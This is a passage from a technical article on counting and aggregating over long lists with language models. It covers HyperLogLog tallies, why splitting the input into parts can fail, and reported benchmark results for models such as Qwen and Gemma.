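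Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, solve this with HyperLogLog, an established method for estimating the number of different items in a stream. It runs beside a language model whose parameters stay frozen:

- A hash function turns each customer number into 64 bits that look random but are always the same for the same customer.
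- The first 11 bits pick one of 2,048 slots.
- The program counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits, adds one, and stores the result in the slot if it is larger than the value already there.

A run of ten zeros turns up about once in a thousand customers, so large values in the slots indicate many different customers. A repeat customer produces the same slot and value, so the tally doesn't change. To merge two parts of the list, the program keeps the larger value in each slot. The result is identical to a single pass over the whole list, which Song and colleagues confirmed with up to 256 parts. The typical error is about $1.04/\sqrt{m}$ for m slots, or 2.3% here, and the tally takes two kilobytes however long the list is.

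The language model uses the estimate to choose between two answers, such as "Handle Immediately" if more than 100 users reported an error and "Continue Monitoring" otherwise. On 174 questions built from *Oolong*, Qwen 3.6 (35 billion parameters) was 28.7% accurate when it read the records directly and 92.0% accurate when it used the estimate. Accuracy for Gemma 4 (31 billion) rose from 43.1% to 99.4%.

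Those gains overstate the benefit because 80 of the 174 inputs exceeded the direct readers' limit of 150,000 tokens and counted as wrong. This put the direct readers below the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. On the 94 inputs that fit, the best prompting method for direct reading scored 57.4% with Qwen and 79.8% with Gemma, against 96.8% and 100% with the tally, so the gains were 39 and 20 points. Qwen's score without the tally was not far above guessing.

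The tally also received the records as structured data, with user IDs and category labels already in place, so the experiment doesn't test the step that limited Thorne and colleagues' system, which is getting the right items out of text. When the same models wrote and ran a Python program on 1,200 of the questions, they answered all of them correctly, while the tally gave 91.1% with Qwen and 99.3% with Gemma. The tally's advantage is that Qwen and Gemma wrote about two tokens per question instead of 1,260 and 209. It can compute distinct counts, overlaps between groups and frequencies, but not minimums, maximums or joins. For fewer than about 139 different customers, an exact list of their numbers takes less memory than the tally.

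Even when Qwen received the exact total and only had to apply the stated condition, it chose the right answer on just 93.0% of the full set of 3,969 questions.

### What each part has to return

As with the distinct-customer problem, correct answers for each part of a list may not contain enough information to answer the question for the whole list. Suppose one worker reads yogurts A, B and C, another reads D and E, and the question is which yogurt is second cheapest. If each worker returns the second cheapest in its own part, the results are A at $3.55 and D at $3.10, which leaves out the right answer, E at $2.95. If each returns its two cheapest, the combined list includes B at $2.80 and E at $2.95, the two cheapest overall. Averages have a similar problem. Song and colleagues point out that the lists (0, 2) and (1) both average 1, but adding a zero to each gives averages of 2/3 and 1/2.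 Each part therefore has to return a sum and a count.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three sources of loss in a system that splits the input. The parts may not contain the information needed to answer the question, the models may misread their parts, and the final step may combine the results badly. Each source leaves a share of the ideal score, and the product of the three shares is the fraction the system keeps. For example, shares of 1, 0.9 and 0.95 leave 0.855 of the ideal score.

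They also prove that splitting must outperform a single model on long enough inputs, under two assumptions. The first is that the single model's loss, measured as the negative logarithm of its score, grows faster than linearly with input length. The second is that the loss per part of a split system stays below a fixed limit. The p^n formula from earlier sections illustrates this. A model that misses 1% of the items in a 500-item list counts them all correctly less than 1% of the time. If it misses only 0.1% when it reads fifty at a time, the chance rises to 61%. Errors still add up over the list, but splitting makes each item easier to read, as the results of Shan and colleagues suggest, since their models missed more records in longer texts.

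Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the input made little difference to plain lookups but helped with finding the kth smallest number in a list, answering questions about a text and summarising. Weaker models that read the input in parts could beat GPT-4o reading it all at once. Trying each part size on five documents was usually enough to find a size close to the best.

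Splitting failed on the sixth task, which was to identify a speaker whose name the researchers had hidden in a script. The clues are spread across the dialogue, and no single part contains enough of them.

### Questions that resist splitting

Joins fail in a similar way when the facts they combine fall into different parts, as with Fusion-in-Decoder. For "Whose spouse is a doctor?", the workers can instead return every marriage and every job, and a program can match them by name. That works when the link is an exact name. When the model has to judge whether two entries match, such as two differently worded descriptions of the same yogurt, it has to see them together. Covering every pair of parts takes 45 calls for 500 products in ten parts, and 4,950 calls for 5,000 products in a hundred parts.

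Some items also can't be interpreted correctly on their own. A product description may read "same as above, but organic". A player in a game transcript may take back a roll several lines after making it. Thorne and colleagues describe a later fact replacing an earlier one, as when Samantha works for Apple and then for Twitter, but leave this case to future work. A worker that reads only the first fact returns the wrong employer, with no sign that anything is missing.

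A cut can also fall in the middle of an item, causing both workers to skip it or both to count it. Overlapping the parts protects against skipped items but repeats others, and a program can remove the repeats only if each item has its own number. When Xu and colleagues overlapped neighbouring parts by 1,000 tokens, the results were mixed and the gains mostly small.

Recursive calls also raised the average price of an *Oolong* question from $0.14 to $0.43 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The typical run was cheap, but a few went on far longer than necessary. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions because without it the model made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

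### Lists that nobody splits

For the yogurts, the easiest remedy is often not to give the model the list. The shop already stores prices and dietary information in a database, so the model only has to turn "the cheapest one without strawberry" into a filter and a minimum for the database to compute. Beygi and colleagues' T5 did part of this when it wrote out constraints for a new search.

People also paste emails, reviews and meeting notes into a chat window and ask a question about all of them, so many lists don't come from a database. A developer can build splitting into the product so that users never notice it, but the model still has to recognise when a question calls for it. In tests by Lumer and colleagues, the main agent sometimes answered without launching any sub-agents, mostly on the longer inputs, where splitting matters most.

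Unaided accuracy also matters when the list is split, because each sub-model answers a question about a short list on its own. If one sub-model miscounts its fifty yogurts, a program that adds up a hundred of these counts will return a wrong total for the 5,000.
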